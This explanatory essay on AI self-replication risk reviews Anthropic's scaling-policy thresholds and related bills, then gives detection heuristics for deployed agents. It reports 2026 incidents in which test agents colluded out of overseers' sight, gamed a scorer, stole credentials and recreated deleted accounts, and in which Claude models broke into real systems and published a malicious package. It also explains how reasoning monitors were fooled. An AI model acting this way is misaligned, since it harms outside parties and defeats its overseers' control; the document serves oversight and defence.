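Anthropic wanted models to reach its warning threshold well before they became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold gap between the two points in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in methods. It planned to test its models whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months. A model that fell just short of the threshold at one test could therefore reach almost four times the threshold by the next, which is still below the sixfold level where it was expected to become dangerous.

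If the alarm sounded before the ASL-3 precautions were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and check whether the alarm was false. If it was, the company would write new tests. Otherwise, training could not resume until the precautions were in place. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down the weights, and its executives would consider deleting them.

The required precautions were mainly defences against human thieves. Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive in the real world, or to get past even simple measures to stop it stealing its own weights. The company worried that somebody else would steal the model and that later improvements might enable it to survive and spread. It also promised to log its staff's use of such models, keep the logs for at least 30 days, and monitor them for unexpected attempts by the AI to act in the real world.

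The policy included an early guess at ASL-4, which is closer to what most people would call a replicating AI. One possible sign was a model "unambiguously capable of replicating, accumulating resources, and avoiding being shut down" indefinitely, although focused human intervention could still stop it. The safeguards Anthropic sketched for ASL-4 were much stricter than those for ASL-3. They included outside audits, evidence that the model would not try to undermine safety measures, and automatic detection of attempts to copy weights out of the company, with alarms that would trigger a shutdown.

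### From threshold to checkpoint

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, changed the replication threshold to a "checkpoint". Version 2.2 of the policy (2025) contains the fuller text. A model reaches the checkpoint if it can perform by itself a wide range of advanced software tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic says these tasks "could be precursors to full autonomous replication or automated AI R&D".

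Reaching the checkpoint did not automatically bring in stronger safeguards. Instead, Anthropic would aim to be close to ASL-3 security by then, publish an update on its progress, and begin testing for more advanced abilities. The thresholds that did require safeguards now concerned weapons and AI research. There were two for research:

- AI R&D-4: the model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company must then have ASL-3 security and explain in writing how it has reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals.
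- AI R&D-5: the model can dramatically speed up AI progress, so that one year brings as much growth in effective compute as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, which makes the threshold 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year. It requires security strong enough to keep out state-backed thieves.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. It had first adopted the replication threshold to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not require ASL-3 precautions. It added a threshold for AI research because rapid progress in that field could outrun Anthropic's ability to evaluate and address new risks.

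The first reason is valid up to a point, since a model that completes three fairly simple tasks once in ten attempts is a long way from surviving on the internet. But if a threshold is too low, that is a reason to raise it, and the change log, which now runs to July 2026, records no harder test of replication. The ASL-4 guess was an obvious candidate for one. The 2025 policy also had a watch list for abilities that might be dangerous but did not yet have a settled threshold, and it listed only cyber operations.

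The change was smaller in practice than on paper because Anthropic's tests for the replication threshold had already become tests of general software ability. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and acknowledged that it had replaced the five placeholder tasks in its most recent tests, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first. It considered the new tasks a better test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It also found that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that tests in one area had not been designed to guarantee the sixfold gap.

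In 2025, OpenAI moved replication to a research category in its Preparedness Framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, added a replication scenario to its regular risk assessment in February 2026.

### The 2026 policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
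- helping expert teams to make new kinds
- having the access and ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating research, or greatly speeding it up, in fields such as weapons development and AI itself

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) covers the same four areas in revised wording. Replication appears only in the change log's explanation of the 2024 decision.

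The sabotage threshold would cover some cases of replication. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects these to be mainly systems inside the large AI companies. An agent there that copied its own weights to an outside server could fall under the threshold. But a customer's agent might rent a server, earn enough to pay the bill and set up a second agent that nobody knows about. If neither agent has access to anything sensitive or is automating research, none of the four thresholds clearly applies.

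The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's commitments about what happens when a model crosses a threshold. In 2023 the company committed to pausing if it did not have the right precautions. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic (2026) noted when announcing the new version that the policy is voluntary.

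Sen. Bernie Sanders has objected to this kind of arrangement. In a press release, his office quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause alongside other companies' commitments and complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up its words. The criticism applies to thresholds in general, since a company that writes its own threshold can also rewrite it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, though some of the revisions fixed real problems and the company published its reasons each time.

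Losing the original replication threshold has probably made little difference to the security of Anthropic's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, rates the model as able to help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. That rating alone commits the company to its ASL-3 protections. The more important loss is the idea behind ASL-4, since no later threshold covers a model's ability to support itself, spread and avoid shutdown in the real world.

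The same system card's summary of Anthropic's current tests under the policy covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and alignment, which here means the risk that the model itself acts harmfully. It does not mention replication. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Incidents can therefore change the company's risk assessment even where it has no threshold for the behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists weight security and sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment) among the company's defences against misaligned models. Both would also hinder an agent that tried to copy itself elsewhere.

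### How hard the research threshold is to judge

Anthropic's experience since then is evidence about whether a broader measure works better. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

The new policy replaced AI R&D-4 with a different test, which Anthropic revised in April and again in July. Under the July wording in Anthropic's policy, the company crosses the threshold in either of two situations:

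1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

Twice as fast here means two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 81. Anthropic decided in July that AI tools making researchers much faster would not count if other obstacles kept overall progress from accelerating. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

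The outside reviewer METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but disagreed about whether they had crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that they already had. METR had access to extensive private data, so a lack of information does not fully explain the disagreement.

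METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. In its November 9 system card, Anthropic likewise judged that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold as a company, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

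The research threshold partly describes how fast a company is progressing, so no test of a single model can show that the company is below it. It also depends on comparing actual progress with an estimate of what would have happened without AI. A replication test is much simpler because it only checks whether there is a working copy on the second machine at the end of a run.

### Laws and bills

Self-replication is a "red line" in international statements. That line becomes a threshold only when someone specifies how to tell that a system has crossed it and what must happen next.

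Public rules often use broader categories. In the European Union's Code of Practice, for example, replication could come under loss of control. Companies also have to reconcile their own policies with laws such as California's SB 53. Anthropic cites SB 53 as an example of a law that may define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, and addresses such requirements in separate documents.

In the United States, the most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence as well as imposing the ban. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities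 across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, or that is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that tried to evade the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

The summary gives subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks as its two examples of dangerous capabilities that the new department would make developers remove. It does not name replication. Subverting shutdown commands is a form of self-maintenance. An unauthorised cyberattack could help an agent acquire resources or spread, but the example also covers attacks that do neither.

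The scope of the ban depends on whether "subverting shutdown commands" means an ability or a tendency. A ban on the ability would cover models already on sale in 2025, such as those that resisted shutdown in Palisade Research's maths test. If the law covered only a tendency, whether a model violated it could depend on how its instructions were worded, as resistance did in that test. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a related objection, that by the sponsors' own account AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. Supporters could answer that the bill is meant to do this, since it would also pause advanced development until the new regulator has rules in place. Still, a developer facing prison would need a much more exact definition than the summary provides.

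Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models the government considers too dangerous. The companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their most powerful systems.

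The bill would work well against an agent whose model runs on the company's own servers, even if the agent has copied only its scaffold elsewhere. It would do little about a copy of the weights on somebody else's machine. A law that relies on an off switch therefore depends on the model not having copied itself to machines the company does not control, but the requirements that Politico describes do not include a test of whether a model can do this.

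The table shows which of the four properties each text names. For the bills, it follows the sponsors' summary and Politico's account.

| Text | Resource acquisition | Self-replication | Self-maintenance | Adaptation under selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: ASL-3 | yes, in the aims of the tests | yes, as the threshold | yes, in the aims of the tests | no |
| Anthropic, 2023: guess at ASL-4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
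| Anthropic, 2025: checkpoint | yes, as a later danger | yes, as a later danger | yes, as a later danger | no |
| Anthropic, July 2026: thresholds | no | no | no | no |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | no | no | yes, as subverting shutdown | no |
| AI Kill Switch Act | no | no | no, but requires a means of shutdown | no |

None of these thresholds refers to adaptation under selection. One likely reason is that developers can test a model against a threshold before release, whereas a regulator would have to watch agents in use to detect such adaptation.

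### Whether replication needs its own threshold

The best argument for a separate threshold is that general measures miss the models most likely to spread. The Toronto worm and Palisade's most successful Qwen agent both ran on small open-weight models. Neither model comes close to being able to replace a company's research staff, so both would count as safe under a threshold for automated research.

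Defenders of general measures can reply that a good test of autonomy will pick up the ability to replicate, because replication draws on the same skills as other software work. The Fudan experiments only partly support this. General ability had a correlation of 0.69 with success, so it accounted for about half of the variation (0.69² ≈ 0.48). The scaffold also matters, as the Toronto worm showed.

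A more serious objection is that the ability to replicate under easy conditions is now too common to be a useful warning sign. If small models that anybody can download can copy themselves into a prepared container, a threshold at that level would cover most new models and do little to help a developer identify the dangerous ones. Anthropic made this complaint about its own first threshold, and later results have strengthened it. A useful threshold would have to be closer to the ASL-4 guess, requiring a model to find its own hardware, pay for it or take it, and keep its copies running while people try to remove them. Nobody could safely test all of this on the open internet, but a developer could test the whole sequence on a closed network with active defenders.

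The right response also depends on whether the developer publishes the model's weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can add security and monitoring, and can still switch the model off if it misjudges the risk. It has good reason to worry first about sabotage and automated research, since an agent inside its data centres already has computing power and can do harm without copying itself. A developer that publishes its weights cannot take them back, so the only response that works is to delay or withhold them. This makes a replication test before release far more useful to that developer. Anthropic, whose policies have the most detailed history of replication thresholds of those covered here, does not publish its weights.

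## Recognising the signs in deployed agents

Once an agent has passed its tests and been deployed, its operator has to rely on logs, bills and lists of running programs. Almost any possible warning sign in these records also has an ordinary explanation.

### Signs and look-alikes

| Property | What an operator might observe | Innocent look-alike | Question that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | a server, account or credential that nobody gave the agent | extra servers rented under a rule that the owner set | Did the owner authorise it? |
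| Self-replication | a second working agent on another machine | a sub-agent, or a standby copy that staff installed | Is it outside the owner's accounts? |
| Self-maintenance | a process that comes back after someone stops it | a supervising program that restarts crashed services | Can the owner reverse it? |
| Adaptation under selection | a change that no person made, and that becomes more common among newer agents | one agent revising its notes during a job | Does the change outlast the task? |

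Asking all four questions about any suspicious event is worthwhile because one answer alone can mislead. For example, a nightly backup outlasts the task and may be stored in another company's data centre, but the owner asked for it.

An agent's belief that an action is authorised is not good evidence that it is. In a hacking exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

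### Three ambiguous cases

Suppose an online shop lets its agent run up to 20 servers. When traffic triples, the agent goes from 4 servers to 12, and when traffic falls it goes back to 4. The shop authorised this, and the servers are in its own account. If the agent raises its own limit and starts 25 servers, it has acquired resources without permission, though the shop can still see and remove them. If it rents the extra five from another company under an account it opened itself, the shop may not know they exist. An operator needs to know who changed the limit and whose account is billed, because the number of servers alone is little help in telling these cases apart.

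A coding agent that divides a job among six sub-agents turns one running agent into seven. This is harmless if they all use the owner's account and stop when the job ends. A sub-agent still running the next morning is probably a leftover process, but one running on a machine the owner doesn't recognise, with a password the main agent found in the code, could be the first step of replication. Operators can look for this by comparing the agents that are running against the scaffold's record of the sub-agents it launched.

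The third agent saves its memory to an outside account. This is ordinary storage if the owner chose the account, but if the agent opened it, the owner may be unable to delete the notes. The notes may be most of what a scaffold-only copy of the agent needs, though they are not a running copy themselves. They are also small, so an alarm for uploads the size of a weight file would miss them.

Separate agents can also start collaborating through notes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that unauthorised communication between its agents often began when one agent left a note in an outside system as a memory aid. Other agents found the note and realised they could collaborate there. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed a similar incident in which agents used a little-known German wiki as a message board.

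### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 began on July 8, when OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some of the 898 tasks may have had no solution, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another through a shared software service.

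Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated independently and counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the right answers but had wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject them.

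The agents clearly acquired resources. According to OpenAI's technical report, they found 14 working Hugging Face credentials, ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and used a stranger's account at another company for storage. They also used credentials they had taken to create load balancers, which normally distribute traffic among servers, in OpenAI's cloud account. The load balancers may have exposed internal systems to the internet, though in a log they could have passed for a response to heavy traffic.

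OpenAI's account mentions no agent that copied its weights or set up another agent. On several Hugging Face servers, the agents did install a small control program that fetched their commands and returned the results. This might have looked like a worm to Hugging Face's security staff, but the agents were still running in OpenAI's test environment, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the runs. OpenAI reported that the related models had been shut down by July 23, but then found one more version running on July 29.

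The evidence on self-maintenance is mixed. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, it wiped an earlier message board, and the agents soon made another. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On July 19, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left and used them to regain administrator access. The notes and keys remained after the agents that made them had stopped, so ending a run did not undo its effects.

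The agents showed little sign of self-preservation. Wijk and colleagues found that some took part in experiments that risked ruining their own runs, because the results would help the group. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had little of their computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Nor does this behaviour fit agents simply trying to complete their assigned tasks, since a volunteer would probably fail its own. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to agents adopting goals from one another.

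Later agents also learned methods from earlier ones through the message board. This is a form of inheritance, but neither investigation describes agents with better methods leaving more descendants. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced complicated forms of cheating. Developers can therefore strengthen a dangerous habit even when no agent reproduces.

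OpenAI had several warnings before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. Suspicious activity during a hacking test has an obvious innocent explanation, since the agents are supposed to be hacking. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

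### Anthropic's incidents

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents, covering seven runs, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address in order to publish software. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free email service instead. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that the package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Claude used credentials from one of these systems, which belonged to a security company, to get into a database.

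This was resource acquisition. The package was a tool for stealing information, though from outside the incident might also have looked like replication, because software from an AI agent was running on 15 machines. Anthropic found that each run involved a single instance of Claude, which did not try to hide evidence and had no goal beyond the exercise.

Two of the other cases are evidence against self-preservation as a motive. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task and finding no way to do so. An internal research model ended its attack once it realised that its target was real, though its stopping may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the run from earlier points.

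The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Mythos 5 in August, this time in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

The cases Anthropic reported in October were milder, and some came from the company's internal use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

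- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web tool

Only the first clearly involves computing power that nobody had granted. Submitting a form can do harm but shows none of the four properties, so an operator who watched only for lifelike behaviour would miss it. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

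| Incident | Resource acquisition | Self-replication | Self-maintenance | Adaptation under selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | yes | none reported | partly: lasting accounts and a rebuilt message board | none reported |
| Anthropic's four incidents | yes | none reported | none reported | none reported |
| Anthropic's October cases | in some cases | none reported | none reported | none reported |

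### Replication outside tests

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an agent replicating on its own initiative outside a test. The nearest reports do not describe an agent copying itself. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that an OpenAI system for finding weaknesses discovered instructions that agents copied into their own emails and files. Only text spread between the agents, and OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that agents changed their own underlying model. Operators should want to know when this happens, although it is self-modification rather than replication.

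The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring. According to Axios, two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as severe. This is better evidence, but most of those transcripts came from the company's own testing and training. If somebody else's agent were using an open-weight model to copy itself on rented machines, no AI company would have a transcript.

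### False alarms and second signs

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, and in one of them an agent copies itself without permission. A detector that always catches the real case but wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand will raise about 1,001 alarms. About 1,000 of these are false, so any given alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real.

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At that rate, investigating all 1,001 alarms could take up to about 500 hours of work.

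Requiring a second sign before raising the alarm can reduce this greatly. The expected number of false alarms is

N × P(first sign) × P(second sign, given the first),

where N is the number of harmless runs and both probabilities are for harmless runs. If the signs are independent and each appears in one harmless run in a thousand, the result is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one false alarm. The table assumes that the real case always shows both signs.

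| Rule | False alarms per million runs | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sign | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent signs | 1 | 50% |
| Two signs, where 10% of harmless runs with the first also have the second | 100 | 1% |
| Two signs, where 50% of harmless runs with the first also have the second | 500 | 0.2% |

Two signs are not independent evidence when one innocent cause produces both. A nightly backup writes to an outside account and continues after the task has ended, so seeing both signs is only slightly more suspicious than seeing one. Writing to an outside account is more suspicious when the agent also restores files that the owner deleted, which a backup should not do unless someone asks.

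Requiring a second sign also makes it easier to miss a real case. If each sign appears in 90% of real cases, independently of the other, 81% will show both. An operator who is more worried about misses than false alarms can raise the alarm when either of two monitors flags the agent. If each monitor misses 10% of real cases, the pair will miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same cases.

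Anthropic found a cause of such shared mistakes. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read models' reasoning, the monitors accepted this claim and missed the incident. A second monitor reading the same reasoning could easily have made the same error, so it would be safer to pair the first monitor with one that sees only the agent's actions.

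Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows how to apply two checks at scale. An inexpensive first scan looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. That was about 2.3 million transcripts for every incident found, far too many for people to read.

The right rule also depends on the agent's task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted something out of scope or forbidden in 12.6% of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking-test runs. If the detector in the example looked for that behaviour, 10,000 such runs would produce about 1,260 real alarms and 9 false ones. The rate is probably far lower in ordinary use, since OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions. An operator might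 therefore stop a hacking test at the first sign but wait for a second in routine office work.

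## Which property makes an agent hardest to control

People can control an agent in five ways. They can switch it off, cut its resources, isolate it from other machines, correct it by retraining its model, and predict what it will do. The table rates how much each property weakens each form of control. The ratings are judgements based on the cases described so far.

| Property or combination | Switch off | Cut resources | Isolate | Correct | Predict |
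|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | no | a lot | somewhat | no | no |
| Self-replication | somewhat | no | somewhat | somewhat | no |
| Self-maintenance | somewhat | no | no | somewhat | no |
| Adaptation under selection, with people making the copies | no | no | no | somewhat | a lot |
| Replication and adaptation | somewhat | no | somewhat | a lot | a lot |
| Acquisition and maintenance | a lot | a lot | somewhat | a lot | no |
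| Acquisition and replication | a lot | a lot | a lot | a lot | no |
| All four | a lot | a lot | a lot | a lot | a lot |

An owner can usually stop an agent that has only one of these properties. If the agent has acquired money but still runs on the owner's server, the owner can turn off the server. If it copies itself but has acquired nothing, all its copies run on hardware that the owner supplied, and the owner can stop them by closing one account. Copying alone also doesn't make an agent less predictable, because the owner can study one copy to learn how the rest will behave.

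An agent that can both acquire resources and replicate is much harder to control than an agent that can do only one of these. Its copies can run on machines the owner doesn't know about, under accounts the owner can't close, and the owner can't replace them with a retrained model.

### The rogue-replication scenario

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. These agents form a self-sustaining population that outlives its task and runs without authorisation. Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes described this threat for METR in November 2024. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) cites their work on the possibility that an AI might spread over the internet to computers around the world and coordinate its copies.

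Such agents would need the abilities that ARC Evals grouped as autonomous replication and adaptation. The need for money and computing power limits how far the population can grow. If 15 copies each rent a machine at the $48 a day assumed earlier, and each new copy takes $240 to set up, each copy has to earn about $100 a day for the population to double every three days. After a month there would be about 15,000 copies, paying a total of about $740,000 a day in rent. After two months there would be nearly 16 million, and they would need customers willing to spend about $1.6 billion a day. Growth would slow long before that for lack of customers or processors. Agents that stole computing power would avoid the rent, but they would still face a shortage of suitable machines.

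The population doesn't have to keep doubling to be a problem, however. It only has to replace copies as fast as people remove them.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) rated the models available in August 2025 as well short of the ability to replicate autonomously. GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while autonomous replication was estimated to require completing tasks that take weeks. Agents have since completed some projects that long, but mostly where progress is easy to check, and progress in earning money or staying hidden is not.

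*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a company deploying agents limit their spending, resources and number of copies, but it places rogue replication at the edge of what such a company can address. The limits work only while the agents depend on the company's accounts. Once the copies have spread, no single party has the authority to shut them all down.

### Growth against removal

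If copies double every T days and defenders remove a fraction d of them each day, the population changes each day by a factor of

2^(1/T) × (1 − d).

The number of copies shrinks only if d, the fraction removed each day, is greater than 1 − 2^(−1/T), where T is the doubling time in days. For copies that double every three days, this threshold is about 21%. The next table starts with 15 such copies.

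| Share removed each day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| none | about 15,000 |
| 10% | about 650 |
| 20% | about 19 |
| 25% | about 3 |

Removing 10% a day doesn't stop the growth, but it leaves the population less than a twentieth as large as it would otherwise be. Small improvements also matter a lot near the break-even point.

Delay also makes the copies take longer to clear. With 25% removed each day from the start, the expected number of copies falls below one after about 48 days. If defenders take ten days to notice anything, the 15 copies grow to about 150, and clearing them takes about another 89 days.

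The formula assumes that defenders find the same share of copies every day. In practice, they will probably find the conspicuous ones first and the rest more slowly.

### How fast people have removed real worms

Mirai, which infected household devices such as cameras, video recorders and routers in 2016, shows how quickly a simple program can spread. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, found that it initially doubled about every 75 minutes and reached 64,500 devices in 20 hours. To stop it growing at that speed, defenders would have had to remove more than 40% of the infections every hour. The number of infections levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, then peaked at 600,000 when a variant began infecting devices by a new method, and had fallen to about 100,000 by late February 2017. Some network operators seem to have acted decisively, as infections on Telefónica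 Colombia's network, which had the most, fell by 98.5%.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, worked with a European internet provider to measure directly how quickly infections were removed. The provider quarantined 40 customers with infected devices, blocking their access to nearly all websites until they responded. It emailed another 40 and did not notify a control group of 43. Half of the infections in the quarantined group were gone within 26 hours, compared with 66 hours in the control group, and the emails made no measurable difference.

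Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers from 2008, was far harder to get rid of. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked it across 62 countries. Once it began to decline, the number of infected machines typically fell by 37% a year, and nearly a million remained after six years. Countries with national centres for cleaning up infected computers did no better than the others.

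The daily rates in this table are averages calculated from those results. The last column gives the doubling time at which new infections would equal removals.

| Clean-up | Infections removed | Average per day | Balances a doubling time of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, quarantined | 92% in 14 days | 17% | 3.8 days |
| Mirai, emailed | 77% in 14 days | 10% | 6.6 days |
| Mirai, not told | 74% in 14 days | 9% | 7.2 days |
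| Conficker | 37% in a year | 0.13% | 77 weeks |

Even the quarantine's removal rate falls slightly short of the 21% a day needed to stop the growth of copies that double every three days. With the quarantine, 15 copies would still grow to only about 70 in a month, instead of 15,000. Removal was also faster at first, averaging about 35% a day over the first five days. That early rate may be the better guide, because most copies in a fast-growing population are new.

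Detection was the larger problem. The feed the provider used to decide which customers to quarantine included only about a tenth of the infected devices visible in the researchers' best data. If only a tenth of all copies face quarantine and the rest disappear at the control group's rate, the overall removal rate is about 10% a day.

The contrast between Mirai and Conficker is evidence that self-maintenance matters. Mirai did not survive a restart, so people often removed it by accident when they unplugged a device. Conficker disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus products. Its infections declined about 70 times more slowly than Mirai's did in the control group.

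Some of that gap has other causes. The Conficker figure includes new infections, which offset some of the removals. Internet providers may also have ignored the worm because its makers had abandoned it. Çetin and colleagues couldn't explain why so few cleaned devices caught Mirai again, when most of those in their laboratory were reinfected within an hour.

Defenders did control Conficker in another way. The worm checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions, and defenders registered or blocked those addresses before its makers could use them. According to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010), this eventually involved contacting more than 100 of the registries that manage top-level domains, such as ".com". The effort left most of the infected machines idle, but it did not eradicate the worm.

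An AI agent that runs its own model doesn't have to wait for orders, so cutting its communications wouldn't necessarily make it idle.

### Last resorts

Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against an AI that had already spread around the world and threatened catastrophe.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would shield many computers, and nobody can predict how much damage the rest would suffer. The pulse would also damage the power grid, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

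Another option is to shut down the internet, but it has no central switch. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If these servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because other computers store copies of the records. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

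The last measure is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to find and delete it. A program sent to delete the rogue AI might need so much independence to succeed that people would lose control of it too. But it would have an important advantage, because its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to get past the defences of scattered devices to use their computing power.

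Vermeer judges that none of the three is a reliable solution, although the AI programs seem relatively more promising. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which would probably work better if people knew where the AI was running. The pessimistic conclusion therefore applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide. Ordinary measures remain available against an agent with a few dozen copies at known addresses.

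### The case for replication

Replication is arguably the most dangerous property because operators must shut down every copy of the agent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* states that once an agent has left its original infrastructure and started copying itself, "there is no single off switch".

Suppose that defenders have a 95% chance of finding and removing each copy of an agent, independently of the others. Their chance of removing every copy is 46% if there are 15 copies and 0.6% if there are 100. A single surviving copy can then start the population again. Self-maintenance can make a particular copy harder to remove, but it doesn't increase the number of copies that defenders have to remove.

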